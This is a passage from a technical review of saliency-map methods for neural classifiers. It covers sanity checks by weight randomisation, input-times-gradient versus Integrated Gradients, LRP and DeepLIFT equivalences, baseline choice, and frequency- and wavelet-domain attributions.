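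These maps were signed, with positive scores in red and negative ones in blue, and the colours differed from class to class. In the map for "7", the pixels expected in a 7 tended to be red, and those that a 7 lacks tended to be blue. The maps for "5" had the corresponding pattern. So the maps shared a silhouette, but their colours still contained information about what the network associated with each class, most of which would have been hidden in a map of absolute values.

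Gupta and Arora proposed removing the shared part by making the classes compete. In their method, a pixel keeps a positive score for the chosen class only if it scores no higher for any other class, and a negative score only if it scores no lower for any other class. All other pixels are set to zero. On VGG-19, a larger version of VGG16, the ordinary product map showed a bird whichever layer they randomised, while the competitive map became almost blank.

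The map goes blank after randomisation mostly by chance. If the scores for $k$ classes are random and unrelated, a pixel survives with a probability of about $2/k$, because it is kept when the chosen class has either the highest or the lowest score. (Gupta and Arora give $1/k$.) With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about one pixel in 500 survives. A blank map can't be mistaken for an explanation, but it doesn't show that the surviving pixels in the trained network's map are the right ones. Gupta and Arora judged the quality of those maps by eye. The method also needs a gradient for every class.

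### The reply about signs, zeros and totals

In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) answered an earlier workshop version of the sanity checks. Both had helped create Integrated Gradients, and they limited their reply to that method and to MNIST. They blamed the apparent insensitivity on taking absolute values and on counting pixels that are black in the image and therefore zero in every map.

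The effect of the zeros is large. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and that the other scores are positive and unrelated. The rank correlation is then

$$\frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}$$

which is 0.86 when half of the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern by simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 at one half. So nearly perfect correlations on MNIST require no agreement at all about the digit itself.

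When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute maps fell sharply after they randomised the output layer, then levelled off at around 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to multiplying the gradient by the image. Two maps from networks with random weights had an average correlation of 0.424 on the non-black pixels, because both contained the image as a factor. The log formula predicts a similar value for a digit, 0.38, but it doesn't apply to rank correlation, which would be about 0.31 for the same mix of pixels. The difference between 0.31 and 0.424 may come from a different mix of pixel values in real digits, or from structure that the gradients of random networks share.

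The correlation fell to zero when the signs were restored, even with the black pixels included. Colour maps showed parts of an 8 flipping from positive to negative during randomisation, and whole strokes breaking into disjointed patches. Restoring the signs helps but doesn't remove the silhouette, since Gupta and Arora could still see a bird in signed maps of a randomised VGG-19.

Sundararajan and Taly also noted that the sum of the scores from Integrated Gradients, a method that satisfies completeness, approached zero as they randomised the network. Stretching every map to the same brightness range for display hides this change. The input-times-gradient product generally does not satisfy completeness in networks with bias terms, but Gupta and Arora found that its sum rose roughly linearly with the class score for one image on VGG-19.

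The total is weaker evidence than the signs. By completeness, it equals a difference between two of the network's outputs, which anyone can compute without a map, and it doesn't show where in the image the evidence lies. The random weights in the experiment were also small, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and small weights alone tend to push the output towards zero. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the experiment had not shown attribution methods to be untrustworthy.

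### The choice of task

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objected that similar maps for trained and random networks do not necessarily mean that a method ignores the model. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may respond to it too because the image contains nothing else. The choice of task confounds the comparison because it influences both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers test it on.

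They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another task, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The maps of the trained networks highlighted the relevant object, while those of random networks covered both.

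Yona and Greenfeld tested the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, but not input-times-gradient. Their objection weakens the inference that a method is insensitive because its maps look similar, especially on MNIST. It doesn't explain away the similarity between two maps made by multiplying the same photograph by noise, where no network is involved. Their two-object pictures would be a good test for input-times-gradient, because the multiplication leaves both objects in the map unless the gradient is small on the irrelevant one. If the baboon stayed bright in a map for a network that used only the espresso, the critics would have a clear example of the image hiding what the network relied on.

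### What the randomisation test rewards

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different problem with the test. It rewards low similarity, so a method that ignored the network and drew random pixels would get an excellent score. In their experiments on three ImageNet classifiers, input-times-gradient did well on SSIM, which they attribute to noise inherited from the gradient. When they covered the highest-scoring regions of the image instead, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did better.

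So the same product seems to fail one version of the test because of the image and pass another because of noise. Different scaling may explain this. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1, so a few extreme pixels can push most windows into the quiet range where SSIM is high by default. Binder and colleagues divided each map by its root-mean-square value, which leaves fewer quiet windows.

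Binder and colleagues also argue that maps should not change completely when only the top layers are random. The lower layers still respond to the same parts of the image, and a strong response tends to stay influential. If one group of units is three times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group more influence only about one time in ten. In networks with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the randomised layer. They conclude that researchers can use the test to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, but not to rank methods that pass.

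This argument doesn't apply when every layer is random or when a photograph is multiplied by noise, but it does help explain some recent results. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, reports that SmoothGrad maps kept a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the researchers randomised the classifier layer, and 0.81 after they also randomised the last feature block. The study attributes this to low-level image structure that doesn't depend on what the classifier learned. But the correlation dropped to 0.32 after the next group of layers was randomised, and to 0.26 for a fully random network. If the image alone had been responsible, the correlation should have stayed high throughout, so the lower layers that had not yet been randomised are the more likely cause of most of the early correlation.

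Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes for the test. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. This raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods and slightly narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods. The second uses the entropy of a histogram of each map's scores to check whether they become more disordered after full randomisation, instead of comparing maps. Like the Gini index, a histogram doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so this test can't detect a silhouette copied from the image.

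Researchers still use the original test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and Sarpong and Commey consider passing it necessary but not sufficient for an attribution method.

### What a viewer can read off the map

These replies weaken the claim that the product keeps the image's structure whatever the gradient is, but part of the claim still holds. The image partly determines the magnitudes, to a degree that depends on which brightness counts as zero. If no pixel value is negative, the signs come entirely from the gradient.

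There is much less evidence for the claim that viewers judge by the image's structure. None of these studies asked viewers to tell the map of a trained network from that of a random one. Adebayo and colleagues relied on their own inspection and on similarity measures, and Sundararajan and Taly called for more work on how viewers interpret the differences. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that a recognizable bird makes a map more persuasive.

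Even if both claims are true, the map still contains information about the model. Dividing a signed map by its image recovers the gradient at every pixel where the image isn't zero. With an absolute map, the same division recovers the gradient's magnitude but not its sign. The criticism is better understood as one about legibility, because a viewer can easily see the image's contribution to the map but may not be able to make out the model's.

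*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* recommends looking at each map with and without multiplying the gradient by the input. Another control would be to shuffle the gradient's values among the pixels before multiplying. The shuffled map contains the same image and the same gradient values in different positions, so anything visible in both maps isn't evidence of which parts of the image the model used.

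## Sensitivity or contribution: the case for multiplying by the input

The argument for multiplying by the input is that a pixel's contribution to a score depends on the pixel's value as well as on the model, so the map should include the image. The gradient estimates how a small change to a pixel would affect the score, while the product estimates how much the pixel's present value added to it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes the question of what would make a photographed car more or less of a car from the question of what makes it a car.

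### Two investments

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments.

| | Investment 1 | Investment 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $100,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 | |
| Product | $105,000 | $10,000 | $115,000 |

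An investor with one more dollar to place needs the gradient, which favours investment 2. To find out where the $115,000 came from, the investor needs the product, and most of the money came from investment 1. (Ancona and colleagues print the last contribution as $1,000, but their total includes the correct $10,000.)

They call the gradient a local attribution and the product of input and gradient a global one. A global attribution in this sense still concerns a single input, but it describes the effect relative to a baseline. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) adopts the distinction and recommends comparing local and global methods separately.

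The same reasoning works for pictures if the classifier is linear. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, trained such a classifier on MNIST without bias terms. Its gradient is its weights, so the gradient map for the class "3" is the same whichever digit is in the picture. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) also notes that sensitivity scores for linear classifiers in general do not depend on the pixel values.

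The product maps did depend on the picture, and the values in each map added up to the class score. In a picture of a 3, nearly all of the digit's pixels counted towards the class "3". In a picture of a 6, most of them counted against the class "1". The background was blank because black pixels add nothing to the sum. The digit's silhouette does come from the image, as the critics say, but for this model it also correctly shows which pixels contributed to the score.

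### A dial for every pixel

Suppose that every pixel has a dial $m_i$ that multiplies its value, with all the dials set to 1. The network then sees $m \odot x$, and by the chain rule

$$\left.\frac{\partial S(m \odot x)}{\partial m_i}\right|_{m=1} = x_i\, g_i$$

So the product also measures sensitivity, but to scaling a pixel rather than adding to it. In the investment example, a 1% increase in the first holding would add $1,050 to the final capital, and a 1% increase in the second would add $100.

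*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a related result by fitting a linear model to a classifier's gradients on noisy inputs. If Gaussian noise is added to the image, the fitted weights are the SmoothGrad map, which approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. If the image is instead multiplied by a random factor, the weights are the Integrated Gradients map, which approaches the product of input and gradient as the range of factors narrows. The dial formula shows why, because averaging its right-hand side over images scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 gives Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

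The formula also shows a weakness in the defence. It describes the effect of a slight change in the pixel's value, but "what the pixel added" suggests reducing that value to zero. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, up to a limit of 1. When both inputs are 1, the output is at its limit, and small changes to either input do not affect it.

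| Method | How the dials turn | Scores of the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | Slightly | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | To zero, one at a time | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | To zero, all together | ½ and ½ |

Removing either input alone does not change the output, because the other is enough to keep it at 1. The output falls only if both inputs decrease. Contribution can therefore mean more than one thing, and on this network the product does not capture an effect that Integrated Gradients does.

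### Networks without bias terms

In a ReLU network without bias terms, making the image $t$ times as bright makes the score $t$ times as large:

$$S(tx) = t\,S(x) \quad \text{for } t > 0$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives Euler's theorem for this case:

$$\sum_i x_i\, g_i = S(x)$$

An all-zero image scores zero in such a network, so this is completeness with a baseline of zero. The product also equals Integrated Gradients there.

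Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove a more general version in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. If scaling the image by $t$ scales the score by $t^k$, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals the product divided by $k$. This explains why the product's scores were twice those of Integrated Gradients in the earlier example of $x_1x_2$, where $k = 2$.

Convolutions, max-pooling, average pooling and skip connections all preserve the proportionality, so many standard architectures have it once their bias terms are removed. Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without bias terms and measured the relative difference between input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest scores.

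| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy, with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
| Top-5 accuracy, without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |
| Difference between the maps, with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| Difference between the maps, without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly and made the product agree with Integrated Gradients, apart from small errors in approximating the integral. With biases, the product is a poor substitute for Integrated Gradients. The theorem therefore strongly supports the product in networks without biases, which are practical to use, but only weakly supports it in most networks in use, which have biases.

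Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, derive what is missing from the sum in a ReLU network with biases $b_j$:

$$S(x) = \sum_i x_i\, g_i + \sum_j b_j\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial b_j}$$

The biases here include the constants that batch normalisation introduces. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these were often much larger than the ordinary bias parameters. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) adds that the bias part stays constant until a change in the image switches a ReLU on or off. The product therefore accounts for every small change in the score, but its total can be far from the score.

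Grabska-Barwińska found such a gap in an ordinary ResNet-50. For a photograph of a gazelle, the class score was 18.3, but the sum of the products was far from that. After the biases were gradually removed and the network was retrained, the products added up to exactly the new score of 20.2. The signed maps became more accurate, but the absolute maps improved little, and Grabska-Barwińska concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

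Biases can also make the product jump. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10. At an input of 9.9, the output and the product are both 0. At 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the product is 10.1, and the bias accounts for the remaining −10. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would attribute 0.1 to the input.

Saturation can be described in the same terms. In the earlier example of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, Srinivas and Fleuret's formula assigns the whole output of 1 to the constant at the front. The terms add up to the output, but it is odd that the input gets no credit.

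### When LRP and DeepLIFT give the same map

Ancona and colleagues show that two other methods are also products of the input with a kind of gradient. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by the slope $f'(z)$ at each unit, where $f$ is the activation function and $z$ is the unit's total input. The ε-rule of LRP uses $f(z)/z$ instead. DeepLIFT, in its "Rescale" version, uses the average slope between $\bar z$, the unit's total input at the baseline, and $z$:

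$$\frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$$

| Unit | Backpropagation | ε-LRP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $z = 2$, $\bar z = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU with a bias of −10, $z = 0.1$, $\bar z = -10$ | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Tanh, $z = 2$, $\bar z = 0$ | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sigmoid, $z = 0.01$, $\bar z = 0$ | 0.25 | 50 | 0.25 |

If a network's only activation functions are ReLUs, ε-LRP equals input-times-gradient, with or without biases. This assumes that ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero, is negligible. DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero equals ε-LRP if the network has no biases and its activation functions satisfy $f(0) = 0$. So in a ReLU network without biases, all three methods are equal to each other and to Integrated Gradients.

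Shrikumar and colleagues stated in 2016 that LRP reduces to input times gradient whenever the activation functions are piecewise linear, which is slightly too broad. A ReLU capped at 1 is piecewise linear, but at $z = 2$ its slope is 0 while $f(z)/z$ is ½. The equivalence also fails for the sigmoid, which is 0.5 at zero, so $f(z)/z$ becomes huge for small $z$. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP did not produce meaningful maps with sigmoid units.

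These equivalences do not amount to four independent methods confirming one another. In a ReLU network without biases, they are the same calculation.

### An argument from axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, connect the product to the much wider class of attribution methods that are complete for some baseline $x'$, sensitive, and linear. Sensitivity means that an input that never affects the output gets a score of zero. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores.

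Take a smooth model and split it into its straight-line approximation at the image and a remainder $R$. Linearity lets the method score the two parts separately. Completeness and sensitivity then leave only one way to score the straight-line part, because each of its terms depends on a single input. Writing $\phi(x, S)$ for the method's map, the result is

$$\phi(x, S) = (x - x') \odot g + \phi(x, R)$$

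With a baseline of zero, the first term is input-times-gradient, and the map differs from it only because of the model's curvature. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the remainder is $(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$. Integrated Gradients gives this remainder scores of (−½, −½), so each of its scores for $x_1x_2$ is ½ lower than the input-times-gradient score.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that known faults of input-times-gradient may therefore carry over to every method with these properties. That would follow if the second term were small. They prove a bound on that term, but the bound is weak because it grows with the number of pixel values in the image and the model's maximum curvature. They extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the bends and then gradually reducing the smoothing, which makes the curvature, and therefore the bound, grow without limit.

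The bound also assumes that models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal maps, which is not always true of Integrated Gradients. For example, the output of $0.01\sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$ is always within 0.01 of zero, but with a baseline of zero Integrated Gradients assigns 10 and −10 to the two inputs at the point (1, 1). The measurements by Hesse and colleagues are consistent with this, since Integrated Gradients has all three properties and still differed from the product by 79% to 98% in networks with biases.

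Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also copy from the image because both multiply by the image minus the baseline.

### The black ball

Smilkov and colleagues accept that $x_i w_i$ is a sensible measure of contribution in a linear system. They object that the product leaves the black ball described earlier blank when zero encodes black. They therefore show their results both with and without the multiplication.

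A row of five pixels can reproduce the problem. The model detects a dark spot between two bright pixels using the score $S = x_2 - 2x_3 + x_4$. For a white row with a black pixel in the middle, the score is 2. The last three rows of the table give $(x - x') \odot g$ for different baselines $x'$.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
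| Gradient | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores, black baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores, grey baseline | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scores, white baseline | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Input-times-gradient uses a black baseline here, so it attributes the whole score to the white neighbours, whereas a white baseline would attribute it all to the black pixel. Each set of scores adds up to 2, and the model's score is zero for an all-black, all-grey or all-white row, so neither completeness nor a check for a neutral baseline distinguishes the two. Integrated Gradients would give the same scores, because the model is linear.

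The zero on the black pixel is correct, since blackening a pixel that is already black changes nothing. But someone checking whether the model detected the spot would want to compare the picture with one without the spot.

### The same model in a different encoding

Often nobody chooses the baseline deliberately, because it depends on how the software encodes the image. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST with black as 0 and white as 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate:

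$$w \cdot x + b = w \cdot (x - 1) + \Big(b + \sum_i w_i\Big)$$

The resulting second network gave the same output as the first for every picture, and both were 98.3% accurate. Their gradient maps were identical, but their product maps differed. In the original encoding, the black background is zero, so only the digit can appear in the product map. In the shifted encoding, the white strokes are zero, so the background can appear but the fully white parts of the digit cannot.

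Integrated Gradients had the same problem with a baseline of zero, but not with a black baseline. The value of black shifts from 0 to −1 along with the images, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same.

Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the pictures by a fixed checkered pattern instead of a constant brightness, again with compensating biases. The pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with both baselines, because neither baseline contained it. A baseline that included the pattern would have cancelled it. They also used a hand-drawn cat to work out a shift that would make the cat appear in the product map of one digit. The cat was visible in the map even after they limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction, which kept the digit visible in the picture.

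They conclude that a reliable method should be unaffected by a transformation that makes no difference to the model. Srinivas and Fleuret reply that this holds a global method to a local standard, just as the saturation objection holds a local method to a global one. They argue that no saliency map can meet both standards, because a linear model of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a bias, while a map has only $D$ scores. (Strictly, one could hide the bias in the later decimals of a score, but nobody could read such a map.)

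As the reply explains, the maps differ because the product compares each picture with a black one in the original encoding and with a white one in the shifted encoding. Both maps are legitimate, but a user who doesn't know the encoding can't tell which comparison a map shows.

### What a chosen baseline leaves open

Replacing $x$ with $x - x'$ and stating the baseline deals with the constant shift if the baseline moves with the encoding, and with the black ball if the baseline isn't black. It doesn't fix saturation, because a slope of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. Handling saturation requires a method such as Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, which accounts for the slope between the baseline and the image.

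The choice of baseline remains a judgement. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For MNIST they use black, the background colour. For DNA they use either typical letter frequencies or several shuffled copies of the sequence, whose results they average. Ancona and colleagues consider zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice, and note that a network cannot distinguish a missing pixel from one that happens to have the baseline value. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on such assumptions and that researchers should report them with the map.

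Even with a fixed baseline, more than one map can satisfy completeness. Srinivas and Fleuret describe a model whose score is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At (4, 4) the score is 16. With a baseline of zero, the product gives the inputs 12 and 4, while Integrated Gradients gives them 10 and 6. Both pairs add up to 16. At (1.5, 1.5), Integrated Gradients gives 2.5 and 3.5, so $x_2$ now gets more than $x_1$, even though the slopes are the same as at (4, 4). This makes sense as an account of contributions, because $x_2$ had the steeper slope for most of the way from zero to 1.5, though Srinivas and Fleuret find it counterintuitive.

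### A correct map can still mislead

Euler's theorem applies to a ReLU network without biases whatever its weights. Even when the weights are random, the product map divides the score exactly among the pixels, and pixels with a value of zero contribute nothing. The maps of a trained and a random network can therefore show the same silhouette without either map being wrong, so image structure in a product map need not be an artefact.

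The case for multiplying by the input doesn't show that viewers read the map correctly. An investor who treated the contributions as advice on where to put the next dollar would choose investment 1 and get back $1.05 instead of $10. Viewers make the same mistake if they assume that the classifier is especially sensitive to a pixel because it is bright in a product map. Experiments with viewers are needed to find out whether people do this, because a theorem about sums and slopes can't settle it.

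## Measuring how much each image frequency contributed

A product map can be full of fine detail even if the classifier ignored the fine detail in the image, because some of the map's detail comes from the gradient. Some networks, however, clearly do rely on fine detail in the image. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tests a network that identifies which image generator made a picture. Removing high frequencies made the network's accuracy collapse, while removing low frequencies, which carry most of the visible content, did not.

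Filtering experiments like this one give the network images unlike those it was trained on. Input-times-gradient can estimate each frequency's contribution without changing the image, if it is applied to the image's frequency components instead of its pixels.

### The product in Fourier coordinates

Take the total of the pixel scores and write each pixel as a sum of waves:

$$\sum_n x_n g_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k X(k)\sum_n g_n\, e^{2\pi i kn/N} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k X(k)\,\overline{G(k)}$$

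As before, $X$ and $G$ are the transforms of the image and the gradient. The bar marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the imaginary part. The imaginary parts of mirrored entries cancel, so the contribution of entry $k$ is the real part:

$$C(k) = \frac{1}{N}\,|X(k)|\,|G(k)|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the shift between the image's wave and the gradient's wave. A wave contributes only if it is present in both and they line up. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, the contribution is zero however strong they are, and if the crests of one fall on the troughs of the other, it is negative.

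The dials from the previous section give the same result if we assign one to each wave instead of each pixel. $C(k)$ is then the rate at which the score changes as we turn the dial for entry $k$. The contributions add up to the same total as the pixel scores, so for a ReLU network without bias terms, they also sum to the whole output.

The total of a saliency map's values is the zero-frequency entry of the map's Fourier transform. Every other frequency component sums to zero across the map. The map's fine detail therefore affects how the total is divided among pixels, but it can't show which image frequencies produced the output.

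### One row, three models

The eight-pixel row $x = [1,1,1,1,3,3,3,3]$ shows how different the answers to the two questions can be. The table gives the row's scores for the constant gradient, the alternating gradient and the small edge detector's gradient, all from earlier sections. Each frequency column combines the mirrored entries.

| Gradient | Pixel scores | 0 cycles | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
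|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1, 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge detector | 0, 0, 0, −1, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the alternating gradient, the pixel map changes sign from each pixel to the next, but every frequency contributes zero. The gradient contains only the four-cycle wave, so the model is sensitive only to fine detail at that frequency, and the image has none. The pixel scores of 8 in favour and 8 against cancel exactly.

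Adding a faint ripple to the image, by raising and lowering alternate pixels by 0.1, barely changes the pixel scores, which become $[1.1,-0.9,1.1,-0.9,3.1,-2.9,3.1,-2.9]$. But the output rises from 0 to 0.8, and all of it comes from the four-cycle wave, which is fine detail. Few viewers could tell the new pixel map from the original, even though fine detail contributed nothing to the output before the ripple was added.

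The model with a constant gradient only adds up its inputs, so its whole output comes from the image's overall brightness, even though its pixel map has a sharp edge.

### The head start of low frequencies

Every contribution includes the image's Fourier coefficient $X(k)$ as a factor, and natural images have most of their power at low frequencies. If power falls as $1/f^2$, amplitude falls as $1/f$. A wave of 2 cycles would then contribute 50 times as much as a wave of 100 cycles, if the gradient were equally strong and equally well aligned with the image at all frequencies.

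The number of waves grows roughly in proportion to the frequency, which partly offsets this. If the gradient were perfectly aligned with the image, every frequency would contribute about the same total. When the gradient is unrelated to the image, the contributions have random signs and partly cancel. The typical total then falls as $1/\sqrt{f}$, so it is five times as large at 4 cycles as at 100. Even a network with random weights can therefore appear to rely on coarse structure.

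A gradient that grows with frequency can offset the image's greater strength at low frequencies. For the edge detector, the image is 2.4 times as strong at one cycle as at three, but the gradient is 2.4 times as strong at three cycles as at one, so the two frequencies contribute equally.

Fourier coordinates also limit one of the problems with baselines, because the constant shift that Kindermans and colleagues applied to every pixel changes only the zero-frequency score. Subtracting a pattern, such as their checkered one, still changes the scores at the pattern's frequencies.

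### The Virtual Inspection Layer

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general tool in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*. They attach two layers to the front of a trained network. The first transforms the input and the second transforms it back, so the output stays the same and the network needs no retraining. An attribution method can then score the transformed values between the two layers.

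For any method whose score at time point $n$ is the input $x_n$ times some coefficient, they derive a closed formula for the frequency scores. With input-times-gradient the coefficient is $g_n$, and the formula is the one for $C(k)$, apart from a misprint. (Their final version subtracts the phase of the input's wave where their intermediate steps require adding it.)

The researchers tested the method on artificial signals of 2,560 time points, each a sum of sine waves. A small network was trained to detect which of four frequencies (5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles) were present, and its accuracy was 99.9%. The researchers then measured the average share of positive scores that fell on the frequencies the network was supposed to detect, using 1,000 signals.

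| Signals and coordinates | Input-times-gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise, frequency | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Strong noise, frequency | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Little noise, frequency within windows of half the signal | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Little noise, frequency within windows of a tenth of the signal | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP scored the same as input-times-gradient, because the network was only slightly nonlinear.

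Part of the advantage over the plain gradient comes from the input. The product is near zero at every frequency missing from the signal, whatever the network has learned, just as it is zero on the black background of a handwritten digit. A comparison with a randomised network would show how much of the 0.94 reflects learning. A problem like the black-ball one also arises here, because the correct answer depends partly on which of the four waves are absent, and absent waves get scores near zero.

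In a second test, Vielhaben and colleagues planted a known shortcut by adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, only to recordings of the spoken digit zero. The trained network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the speaker said. The contribution scores for points in time differed visibly from a normal network's only in the silence before and after the word. The scores for frequencies were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

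Their study of heartbeat recordings is less conclusive. Zero frequency, the mean of the signal, had the highest score for 44.3% of the test samples, and they inferred that the classifier relied on the mean instead of the features a cardiologist would use. But the zero-frequency score depends on which signal value counts as zero. A better test would be to add a constant to the recordings and see whether the classifications change.

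### Integrated Gradients in other coordinates

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend Integrated Gradients to any transform $T$ that is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse. They treat the model as a function of $z = T(x)$ and integrate along the line from the transformed baseline $z'$ to $z$. For real values,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i^T = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(T^{-1}(z' + \alpha(z-z'))\big)}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha$$

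Completeness still holds. A linear transform such as the Fourier transform maps a straight line to a straight line, so the frequency scores are $C(k)$ with the gradient at the input replaced by the average gradient along the line, and the input replaced by its difference from the baseline. A nonlinear transform gives a different path through the original signals.

One of their tests uses a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. A clean signal contains the heart's frequency and twice that frequency, while arm movements add others. In one recording where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the two heart frequencies had the highest scores. In another, where the error was 26.78 beats per minute, the high scores were on frequencies unrelated to the heart.

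They then removed the top-scoring 3.125% of features from the signals of 15 people and measured how much the estimate changed in beats per minute. They also repeated the test keeping only those features.

| Features | Change after removing them | Change after keeping only them |
|---|---|---|
| Top frequencies | 66.39 | 37.98 |
| Top time points | 10.13 | 94.58 |
| Random frequencies | 8.53 | 123.71 |

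The frequency scores clearly identify frequencies that the network's estimate depends on. The comparison with time points is less fair, because a few frequencies can hold most of a heartbeat signal's power while a few time points hold very little. Removing the frequencies with the most power, chosen without using the network, would be a useful control. If that changed the estimate by a similar amount, the signal's spectrum would explain most of the result.

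Kechris and colleagues also analyse a one-layer convolutional network, the kind in which Adebayo and colleagues found edges in pixel maps. When the input is a single sine wave, the method assigns the whole output to that wave, in proportion to how strongly the filter amplifies it. This result is reassuring, but completeness guarantees it because only one component of the input is nonzero.

### Wavelets: scale and position together

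A Fourier wave covers the whole image, so its contribution cannot show where the relevant detail was. Wavelets are small patterns, each with a scale and a position. Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, compare the brightness of neighbouring stretches of a row, starting with the left half and the right half, then one quarter and the next, and so on down to adjacent pixels.

*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) estimated the importance of wavelet coefficients by masking them. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) instead computes gradients with respect to the coefficients. One version of its Wavelet Attribution Method applies SmoothGrad to these gradients, and another applies Integrated Gradients, which multiplies them by the coefficients. The paper states that completeness requires a smooth wavelet and excludes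 Haar, but this restriction is unnecessary because the image is a linear function of its coefficients whatever the shape of the wavelet.

One experiment added up the importance at each scale for 1,000 ImageNet images. An ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ResNets did, which agrees with earlier filtering studies. Comparing networks on the same images is a sound use of the method, since the images' own weighting toward coarse scales affects all the networks.

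That preference makes scores for a single network harder to interpret. After randomising a ResNet-18, Kasmi and colleagues found that maps from the Integrated Gradients version stayed more similar to the originals than those from the SmoothGrad version. They attribute this to a bias towards low frequencies that even random networks have. Multiplying by the image's coefficients is another likely cause, at least if they compared magnitudes, because the same large coarse coefficients are factors in the maps from both the original and the randomised network.

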